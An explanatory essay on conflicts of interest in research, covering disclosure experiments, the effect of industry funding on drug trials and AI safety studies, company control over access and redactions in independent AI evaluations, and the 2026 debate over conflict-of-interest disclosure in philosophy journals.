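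However, the study does not show that the doctors discounted the company-funded trials too much. The drugs were invented, so there was no true effect to compare with the doctors' opinions, as there was a true value for the coin jars. Some distrust of even a rigorous company trial is reasonable, since company-funded trials favour the sponsor more often than other trials do, after allowing for quality. A short summary also leaves out many of the choices that could have affected a trial's result.

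Other doctors reacted differently. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that a funding disclosure had no effect on how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of an invented drug. The study also found that psychiatrists who saw drug-company representatives or took company money considered the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised study of general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

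The specialists in the American study knew it was about funding disclosures, which may explain part of the difference. Doctors know they are supposed to distrust company-funded research, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) examined how disclosure affected real reviews. Between 2014 and 2018, the Annals of Emergency Medicine sent 1,480 papers to reviewers. A computer selected which reviewers also received the authors' answers to the ICMJE disclosure form. Every paper in the main analysis had at least one reviewer who received the answers and one who did not, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper.

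The disclosures made no meaningful difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it, so reviewers who knew about the conflict were, if anything, slightly more generous. The journal's editors had said earlier that they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

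Most of the reviewers remembered seeing the disclosures. In a survey afterwards, reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them, but few thought that having or lacking the information had changed their scores. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers how to correct for a conflict. A reviewer could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert's opinion, and the field has not agreed on which is right.

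The trial is weaker evidence about disclosing company funding than about disclosure in general. The form also covered grants from governments, charities and universities, which give a reviewer little reason to lower a score. Only 115 papers reported company funding. Their scores hardly changed either, but with so few papers the trial could have missed a drop of up to about a quarter of a point.

Reviewers may also have doubted the findings more without changing their scores. Løberg, commenting on the trial in Tidsskriftet (2020), the Norwegian medical association's journal, suggested that people judge quality by whether the researchers did the work correctly, and that a conflict may affect credibility instead. The reviewers scored how well the results supported the conclusions, but nobody asked them whether they believed the results.

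### Avoiding a conflict to have nothing to declare

In the experiments on bad advice, the researchers assigned the conflicts and advisers could not refuse them, as people outside the lab often can. Sah and Loewenstein therefore ran the dot experiment again and let advisers choose between earning $5 if their partner guessed accurately and $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 dots too high.

Sixty-three per cent of advisers chose the conflict when their choice would stay secret, compared with 33 per cent when they had to disclose it. The advice improved as a result, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it.

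A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced a similar result. Mandatory disclosure reduced the share who chose the conflict from 39 to 16 per cent. When advisers could decide whether to disclose, just under a quarter chose the conflict, and everyone who turned it down told their partner they had done so.

These results are encouraging, but the advisers gave up only a few dollars, while a researcher may have to give up a grant or access to data. Researchers can also avoid an embarrassing disclosure with less sacrifice by keeping the relationship and changing its form. Cain warns that people may go to some expense to stay just outside the conditions that require disclosure. For example, Professor A could ask Company X to replace the consulting fees with a larger gift to the university, which the NIH regulation does not count.

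### Readers of machine learning papers

Someone who reads a paper without meeting its authors should feel little pressure to follow their advice. But if Professor A briefed a government official in person, mentioned the consulting work for X, and then said that X's model was safe, the official might feel pressure to agree to avoid seeming suspicious. The dice experiments suggest that the official's staff should collect the disclosure beforehand and pass it on.

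Exaggeration is harder to judge. An adviser in the coin-jar experiment could write down any number without penalty. Professor A has to describe a method that reviewers will examine and others may try to repeat, but still has some freedom in choosing prompts and scoring borderline answers. NeurIPS reviewers never see the funding statement, so Professor A has no reason to exaggerate to overcome their suspicions. Moral licensing could still occur, because it depends on how authors feel about having warned people, and authors know from the start that they will have to disclose.

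Readers of machine learning papers probably discount too little after a disclosure, too. Suppose a paper reports that X's model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests. A reader who then learns about the authors' ties to X cannot tell whether an independent test would have found 94 per cent or 80. The NeurIPS statement helps little, because it does not have to include the size of a payment or the company's role in the test. One reader may keep relying on the 95 per cent figure, while another may dismiss a careful test altogether. Many will never see the disclosure, because they read only the abstract and it comes later in the paper.

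Judging by the trial at the medical journal, if NeurIPS collected disclosures before accepting papers, just showing them to reviewers would probably not change many scores. John and colleagues suggest that editors could assign an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods to papers with serious conflicts. NeurIPS program chairs could do the same.

Disclosure rules may also persuade some researchers to turn down company money, but only if they know about the rule before they accept the money and expect readers to notice. In the experiment on voluntary disclosure, partners learned whenever an adviser had chosen to reveal nothing. People are less likely to notice a missing disclosure when nobody points it out. Sah and Loewenstein give the example of films that studios release without showing them to critics first. These films earn more than films with bad reviews because some filmgoers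 do not suspect that anything is wrong. NeurIPS does not provide a standard sentence for authors with nothing to declare, as FAccT once did, so readers may give no credit to a researcher who turns down company money.

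## How companies can influence AI safety findings when ties are disclosed

Readers who know that a company paid for a study still have to work out whether the money changed the result. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare results by funder. They have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

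### Drug and device studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers of this kind, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published the review. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies than in others.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
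|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The first ratio means that if 60 of every 100 studies without company sponsorship found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. The row on harms is the closest to an AI safety test, but its estimate is very imprecise. It is based on only four papers, so the true ratio could be anywhere from well below 1 to nearly 3.

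Company studies did about as well as others on the usual measures of quality in medical research. Reviewers check whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether doctors could predict the assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the authors left out some of the outcomes. Company studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

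The difference must therefore come from things that the standard checks miss. According to *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), the reviewers suggested that it could come from how a company frames the question, designs the study or analyses the data. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak competitor in an otherwise flawless trial. The reviewers also listed "spin", and the conclusions of company studies did match their results less often than those of other studies.

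Part of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when a product has done well in earlier ones, which would give them more successes even if every trial were fair. Lundh and colleagues could not completely rule out this explanation, since sponsors aren't assigned to trials at random, but they still concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. The explanation also doesn't account for disagreement between trials' conclusions and their results.

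The amount of company involvement may also affect findings. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 trials companies funded alone, compared with 80 per cent of the 106 they funded with others. Independent funders may have restrained the companies or preferred questions with less predictable answers.

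### What applies to AI

An AI company that pays for a test of its own model has much the same incentive as a drug company that funds a trial of its own drug, and similar opportunities to influence the choice of tests, the scoring and the wording. A checklist of good experimental practice would detect little of this influence.

The ratio of 1.27 does not apply to AI safety research, though. Drug trials are similar enough for researchers to count the favourable ones, while AI safety papers range from tests of a single product to mathematical theory. An AI company's interests are also less clear than those of a drug company, which wants its drug to work. A reassuring safety test usually benefits an AI company, but an alarming one can advertise how capable its model is or support regulation that hurts smaller competitors.

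Outsiders may also find it easier to correct a misleading AI paper than a misleading drug trial. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics, one of whom said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. But outsiders can repeat a test cheaply only if they can use the same model and data.

### Choice of topic

Companies can shape the evidence by deciding which questions to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing company papers with university papers. They found that company safety research concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training models to behave as intended). Researchers can do most of this work before a model's release. Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities.

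Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 6 per cent of university papers on generative AI and 4 per cent of company papers. The gap is small and varies by topic. Misinformation came up in about 1.5 per cent of university papers and 0.5 per cent of company papers. Hallucinations and other accuracy errors came up more often in company papers (1.6 per cent) than in university papers (0.8 per cent).

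Commercial incentives could explain this pattern. Customers complain when a chatbot gives wrong answers, so a company has a reason to study the problem, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. But universities also have medical schools and social scientists, and companies may study harms in use without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to a belief, common among AI safety researchers, that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. People can hold that belief sincerely whoever pays them. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16 per cent against 12.

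The counts are also rough, because a language model sorted the safety papers into categories and some of the keyword comparisons use fewer than ten company papers.

An earlier study by Hagendorff and Meding found less difference between companies and universities. In the conference papers they searched, the share written only by academics fell by about 3 percentage points a year from 2015 to 2019, while the share written by academics and companies together rose by 3.6 points. Papers written only by industry authors used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security" about as often as academic papers did. Hagendorff and Meding concluded that universities were not ethically superior in this respect.

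Counting words is a weak test of that, because it treats a paper that exposes a privacy failure the same as one that promotes a company's privacy software. The study also classed the Vector Institute in Toronto as industry, although governments provide most of its money. Still, Hagendorff and Meding expected companies to influence mainly what researchers study, and warned that companies might also suppress unwelcome results.

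Disclosure does little to limit companies' influence on which topics get studied. Even if every paper had a complete funding statement, readers would not know which studies had never been done. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found an imbalance of topics in social media research, where company ties were rare in work on how the platforms operate.

### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known account of how funding can steer research towards harmless questions (Abdalla and Abdalla, first posted in 2020) compares technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954 American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 could cite more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

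Most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions and rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive. They looked for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. A scientist could disclose this funding and publish sound work on the basic biology of cancer, and the companies would still have kept that scientist from studying cigarettes.

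Abdalla and Abdalla used their search of computer science professors' websites and CVs to show how far technology companies could have similar influence. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 per cent) had. When they also counted past jobs and support during training, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a tie. Another sixteen ethics researchers had published too little about their finances to judge, so the share among all 49 was at least 65 per cent.

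These counts show that company money was common, but not that it changed anyone's work. Ethics researchers were hardly more likely to have received a grant than other computer scientists, so companies do not seem to have singled them out. A single award early in a career counted the same as continuing support. One of the two authors had interned at Google, which would count as a tie under their own definition.

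Abdalla and Abdalla accept several objections to their analogy between technology and tobacco companies. Tobacco companies' intentions became clear only after lawsuits made their internal documents public, and nobody has comparable documents from technology companies. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and it is much easier to attribute a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a negative gut reaction, because earlier readers could not see how funding might sway research. That choice may help readers understand the argument, but it is a reason not to treat the resemblance itself as evidence.

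The comparison also fits some of today's AI companies poorly, because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, pointed out in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the company's chief executive had publicly called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". But a company that warns about AI in general may still want a favourable report on its own model.

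### Access to models, data and computing

Companies have training data, internal test results, failure reports and records of how people use their models. Outside researchers usually have much less. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes it hard for universities to examine or reproduce the systems that matter most. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access and require the company's approval for publication.

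A company can influence findings without asking for a favourable result, by giving access only to researchers whose approach it likes. Researchers who want access again also have a reason to be tactful, as in social media research. Abdalla and Abdalla thought it nearly impossible to do critical work without a company's cooperation, so the academics best placed to find problems are often those with a conflict of interest.

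Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Conversation records contain private information, and some technical details could help criminals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cites the risk of helping criminals and adds that some information, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Strauss and colleagues also point to less respectable motives, since detailed records could help people who sue the company.

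In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can check things that outsiders could not. Earlier in the year, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

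Evaluators inside a company need its permission to stay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive has compared such evaluators, have legal authority.

Professor A is in a weaker position than METR. Company X has given Professor A $30,000 worth of free access to its models and could decline to renew it. Readers would learn about the access from a funding statement, but not whether Professor A softened a sentence to keep it.

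### Control of publication

Even after the researchers have finished, a company can also influence what readers learn. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own risk assessments under its agreement with Anthropic, and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

One example is METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

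For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

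Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is believable, particularly for a report on how to speed up AI research. White also told the parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, and White conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

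The notice about redactions is still more useful than an ordinary funding statement because readers can see what the company did to this particular report. FAccT's questions about a funder's role once served a similar purpose. Some reports lose less to redaction. METR also assessed four AI companies in a pilot project and said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that there had been no important redactions beyond those it noted.

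In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has replaced it.

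Companies have the most freedom when they publish their own findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

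Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate, and a cautious company might reasonably choose it. But it made the result sound more reassuring than the private version did. Readers already knew that Anthropic had written the report, so disclosing its interest would not have corrected that impression. METR could point out the difference because it had read both versions.

### Future jobs, contracts and shares

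Researchers may also avoid offending a company because they hope to work there. Abdalla and Abdalla found that past jobs and training grants were common among professors, and Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and AI companies. Neither study measured whether the prospect of a job affects what researchers conclude, so this mechanism has the least direct evidence.

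Companies may hire safety researchers simply because they are good at relevant work. These hires also spread knowledge about how the models behave. Finding a serious flaw in a company's model could even improve a researcher's chances of a job there, if the company wants people who are good at finding flaws.

Disclosure rules mostly miss an interest in future employment because they cover what has already happened. NeurIPS asks about revenue "promised to be paid", which might include a signed job offer but not a hope of receiving one. Professor A's student would have to disclose the internship at Company X, but not a plan to apply for a permanent job there next year.

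Evaluation firms have a similar interest in future contracts. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to keep its client happy, although missing something serious could damage its reputation.

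Friendships can have the same effect without any payment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. The evidence for this criticism comes from METR's own disclosure, which did not weaken the ties it reported.

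Employees who own shares have a more direct interest, because they may lose money if a safety finding delays a product. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but this rule cannot apply to its own safety researchers, who may be paid partly in shares. Owning shares can also give researchers a financial reason to report problems, since an accident after release could cost shareholders far more than a delay before it.

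### The case for company involvement

Companies have the models, and some of the most important tests must happen before anyone outside can use them. Companies also employ many of the leading experts. In Strauss and colleagues' study, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities included. Hagendorff and Meding found that two fast-growing topics appeared in industry papers about two years before they appeared in academic papers. As with auditors, excluding everyone with a company tie would lose much of this expertise.

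Evaluators need skill as well as independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. An independent team that does not know how to get the best performance out of a model may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

Companies also publish unflattering findings about their own products. Anthropic has reported that people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and a network of fake political accounts. Its researchers have published work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Companies have good commercial reasons to look for such faults, because customers will eventually find them.

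Anthropic also sometimes accepts criticism from outsiders. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic still invited METR into its offices a few months later, which suggests that it can tolerate bad news.

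Several of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research, and one policy manager at a non-profit complained that people trust the companies because they supposedly have the best scientists. But participants also valued the companies' data and talent, and one suggested that companies should act more like academics instead of keeping their tests private. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so company researchers had little chance to answer the criticism.

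These are strong reasons to involve companies in safety research, but weaker evidence that company ties do no harm. In the study of highly cited clinical trials, 24 of the 303 trials funded only by companies did not favour the sponsor. Picking out those 24 would show that drug companies publish some unfavourable findings, but not whether such findings are as common as they would be without the ties.

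### Whether ties change the conclusions of AI safety papers

Strauss and colleagues, Hagendorff and Meding, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether safety papers with company ties reach different conclusions from those without.

A proper test would start with a narrow question that several groups have studied, such as how often a particular model version gives dangerous medical advice. People who did not know the authors' ties would classify each result as favourable or unfavourable to the developer. They would also record how hard the testers had tried to make the model fail, because a team with privileged access might find more faults and so appear less biased than it was.

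Hidden ties would also make the comparison less clear. If the researchers mistakenly recorded Professor A's paper as independent, they would be counting a paper by a Company X consultant in the group meant to show what research looks like without company money.

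## The 2026 call for disclosure in philosophy journals and proposals that go further

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor (University of California, Irvine) and Craig Callender (University of California, San Diego) published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their conflicts of interest. They were worried mainly about AI companies, which now pay philosophers through research centres, fellowships and consulting. O'Connor told the journal Science that industry and philosophy had become much more closely connected in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). About 170 people had signed the letter by the time the two explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

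### What the letter asks for

*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, a post on the blog Leiter Reports, encourages readers to sign the letter. The letter's main demand is that all philosophy journals require authors to disclose any potential conflict that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. Financial conflicts include jobs, consulting, grants and investments in relevant companies. Non-financial conflicts include current and former affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

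This list is clearer than the NeurIPS rule because it names both investments and model access. If Professor A turned the safety test into a philosophy article, all five ties to Company X would probably belong in the disclosure.

Some philosophy journals already had rules like this, so O'Connor and Callender exaggerate a little when they call the field's disclosure norms "basically non-existent". *Philosophy of Science* has one of the strictest. Its authors must, under Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*, disclose all research funding from the past 36 months that came with restrictions on its use, even if it did not support the article. They have to disclose unrestricted money and other ties only if someone could reasonably think them relevant. Editors see the disclosures during review but anonymous reviewers do not, and the journal publishes the disclosures with the article.

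Two other journals, Philosophy and the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, ask for declarations of competing interests, according to Cambridge University Press's *Policy on prior publication* and *Preparing your materials*. The Australasian Journal of Philosophy collects information on funding and conflicts for its editors but does not show it to referees.

At least one leading journal, The Journal of Philosophy, has changed its instructions. A representative of the journal wrote under the Daily Nous post that the editors would consider the letter before they reopened submissions in August. In the guidelines posted for the reopening, the journal asks for a statement on funding and another on potential conflicts of interest. It asked for neither in its *Memo to Authors* (2024). The timing suggests that the letter had some effect, but the new guidelines don't mention it, and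 the editors could have planned the change earlier. The guidelines don't define a conflict or specify whether readers will see the statement.

In 2003, a similar campaign by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, changed the rules at more prominent journals. CSPI organised a letter to journal editors, and its *Journal editors urged to disclose conflicts of interest* publicised cases such as a review of treatments for mood disorders whose author had not disclosed a patent on a treatment the review favoured. Brickley reported in *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial Conflicts* that Nature tightened its policy and Science re-emphasised its existing one. But the 2026 audit of social media research found many undisclosed ties in those same journals, so philosophers should not expect a new rule to be enough by itself.

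### Why a few funded voices could matter

O'Connor and Callender base their case on what they call the tobacco strategy, a set of techniques that cigarette companies developed and other industries copied. Most of these techniques break no academic rules. A soda company, for example, can pay for honest research on exercise, which draws attention away from sugar.

O'Connor had made a longer version of the argument in 2025 in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, written with Joseph Bak-Coleman and two colleagues. They describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views or methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those researchers publish and win promotion, and some go on to edit journals. In heart research, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe, and many of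 those scientists became prominent without having to change their minds or falsify results.

The same could happen in philosophy. A company might look for a philosopher who sincerely believes that a world without work could still be meaningful, and pay for that philosopher's next three books. Even if each book were well argued, readers would get a distorted idea of what philosophers think.

Callender argues that this can work even if industry pays for only a small part of the literature. Public and non-profit bodies funded most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer. A handful of scientists had a large effect on climate change denial, and legislators and journalists used industry-funded reports far more than the number of those reports would suggest.

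These examples involve factual questions, on which a few dissenting experts can make the evidence look unsettled. Philosophers already disagree about most questions, so one more dissenter may impress a legislator less. But a company accused of acting unethically would benefit from having a professor of ethics on its side.

O'Connor and Callender do not show that company money has changed what philosophers conclude. They say that fears of AI ethics being captured by industry "may or may not be right". Callender pointed readers to the Abdallas' study of funding in computer science, but admitted that it was dated and had very little data. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on proof of capture, because without disclosure it would be hard even to find out how many philosophers take company money.

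### Stronger incentives in the other direction

Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, accepts disclosure but thinks the letter concentrates on a minor problem. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) points out that a grant from Anthropic cannot make a sound argument unsound. He still thinks authors should disclose industry funding, because readers can check an argument but can't tell which questions the author avoided or whether a strong objection deserved more than two sentences.

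However, Kumar argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because academics gain from criticising it. Journals are more likely to accept an article that finds a problem, and grants go to people who can describe problems that need research. AI has also made teaching harder and may reduce the status of people who make a living from their knowledge. Kumar therefore thinks a few enthusiasts with company funding make the literature less one-sided.

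Kumar also thinks foundations distort research more than AI companies do. The Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. Kumar cites a report in The Atlantic in which some academics said they had twisted their research to fit. He argues that disclosing a Mellon grant would make little difference because most readers share the foundation's politics.

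Callender replied that a biased minority can still do damage. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives are still the larger distortion, and that a call to disclose company money is therefore "correct but misleading".

Neither of them has counted the articles or measured the distortion. Philosophers might criticise AI mostly because it deserves criticism, and Kumar concedes that the right balance depends on how harmful AI really is. Weinberg (2026), in *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy*, also describes some evidence against the broader claim of ideological capture. Two philosophers, Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, examined whether political goals had taken over scholarship in academic philosophy and found the field "generally healthy" in this respect. But they were judging their own field, and it could still reward pessimism about AI even if political goals haven't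 taken it over.

Even if Kumar is right about career incentives, a disclosure form can do little about them. Nearly every academic wants to publish, so disclosing that wish would not help readers distinguish one author from another, as disclosing a consulting contract with Company X would. The same dispute has occurred in medicine, where The New Republic reported a critic's complaint that rules single out industry even though the pressure to publish can also lead to bad science.

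Kumar's point about foundations is harder to dismiss. Foundations pay for a lot of philosophy, including work on AI. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the foundation Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a research group that mainly studies the effects of transformative AI. The letter does cover this kind of money, since it calls for disclosure of all external funding. Kumar followed the same principle by listing the essay's funders at the end, which included the John Templeton Foundation but no AI company.

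### Burden and unclear boundaries

Patrick Lin, a philosopher in California with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about how journals would put it into practice. In the comments under O'Connor and Callender's post, Lin complained that each affiliation needs a separate entry on the National Science Foundation's forms. Lin also doubted that anyone could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips.

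O'Connor replied that some extra work was no reason to let industry influence stay hidden. She added that travel falls under typical disclosure policies and that California professors must already report it. Lin answered that this duty applies only in some cases, such as when the trip is part of a research grant.

Each of them is partly right. California's Form 700-U asks about travel, but only researchers who accept private money for a project have to file it. NeurIPS, the NIH and the medical journals' form all ask about paid travel, though Lin knew of no academic discipline that treats it as a conflict. A look-back period would remove much of the burden, since few people would struggle to list their trips from the past three years.

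Lin also worried about where disclosure should stop. If the aim is to reveal motives, journals could also ask about religion, politics or voting records. Lin noted that Science already asks authors about personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. O'Connor thinks industry is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that churches and political parties sometimes protect dangerous things too.

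A better reason to treat money differently from beliefs is that a journal can ask about a payment without judging anyone's opinions, and the author can refuse future payments. Lin also feared that the public or government agencies could use the information against authors, which is a much stronger objection to disclosing beliefs than to disclosing fees. Lin suggested starting with ties that the law already requires people to disclose. That would be easy for authors but would miss most of the ties in question. For example, Professor A could have a consulting contract with X and no legal duty to tell a journal.

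Kumar objected to other details, including the disclosure of close friendships with company employees. Kumar also thought it unfair to apply a new rule to old articles, and thought a correction would be enough where the letter mentions retraction.

### What might come after disclosure

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to telling readers about it and considered a note at the end of an article harmless. Greco was more concerned by a remark in O'Connor and Callender's post that the field would probably need more than disclosure. Their historical examples included journals that refused to review tobacco-funded papers. In Greco's view, a rule against reviewing industry-connected work would be "something else entirely".

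Callender answered that the letter calls only for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also described measures between transparency and cutting ties, such as an internal ethics review of gifts.

Kumar then asked why Callender would not cut ties with AI companies if they were as harmful as tobacco or oil companies. Nobody in the discussion answered. In the essay, Kumar warns that signatories who believe the comparison may want to ban or shun colleagues with AI funding. Kumar is speculating about what other people will do, and O'Connor and Callender propose neither in the letter. But they do write in its closing paragraph that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure", so Greco's question was fair.

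Editors at PLoS Medicine have also doubted that disclosure is enough, warning that it leaves the conflict in place and may make bias worse, as Williams reported in The Scientist. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their colleagues make some of the most detailed proposals for going further. They reject a complete separation of universities from industry, because companies have data that researchers need.

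### Audits, corrections and registers

One proposal is for journals to audit the articles they have already published. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, but a search of a publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The comparison is loose because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. But a journal could use a list like Meta's to check its own authors with fairly little effort.

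Outside checks have prompted some authors, such as José Baselga, to promise corrections, but they take staff time that journals say they don't have.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* also recommends penalties, including mandatory retraction for authors and removal from the reviewer pool for reviewers. Mandatory retraction seems too harsh for an honest omission. Cambridge University Press usually reserves retraction for articles with unreliable findings or serious misconduct, and an article can be sound even if its author forgot to mention a grant. A correction would give readers the missing information without removing the work.

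Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a database of conflicts that many journals could share to reduce honest mistakes. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, J.P. Loo proposed a similar standing "register of interests" that each article could refer to. A researcher would enter a tie once, and readers could see how it changed over time. Loo's example was a philosopher who takes subsidised trips to snail farms and later writes about taxation with money from the snail industry. The register would already list the trips, even though they seemed irrelevant at first.

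The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* says it would be easy to win support for a central database but much harder to decide who should pay for it and take responsibility for its mistakes. A register that researchers fill in would also contain only what they choose to report.

Open Payments avoids that problem because companies supply the entries. It has also helped researchers study the effects of small gifts, which would have been very hard without the register. Ciurria (2025), writing about private donations to philosophy, cites research in which doctors who received a meal worth less than $20 prescribed more of the company's drugs. Companies may invite doctors who already like their products, so the meal may not explain the whole difference. A version for AI would need a law requiring companies to report what they give to researchers.

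### Recusal and the review of gifts

Lin asked why a disclosure rule should cover authors but not the editors and reviewers who decide what gets published. Philosophy of Science already requires reviewers to declare competing interests and to withdraw if the editor cannot reduce the problem enough. Its editors must also step aside when appropriate.

Recusal removes a conflicted person from the decision, so readers don't have to correct for the conflict. But the journal loses some of its best-qualified reviewers, which matters in a small field where most experts have worked with the same few companies. Recusal also depends on people stepping aside when they should, and some editors in the social media audit apparently did not.

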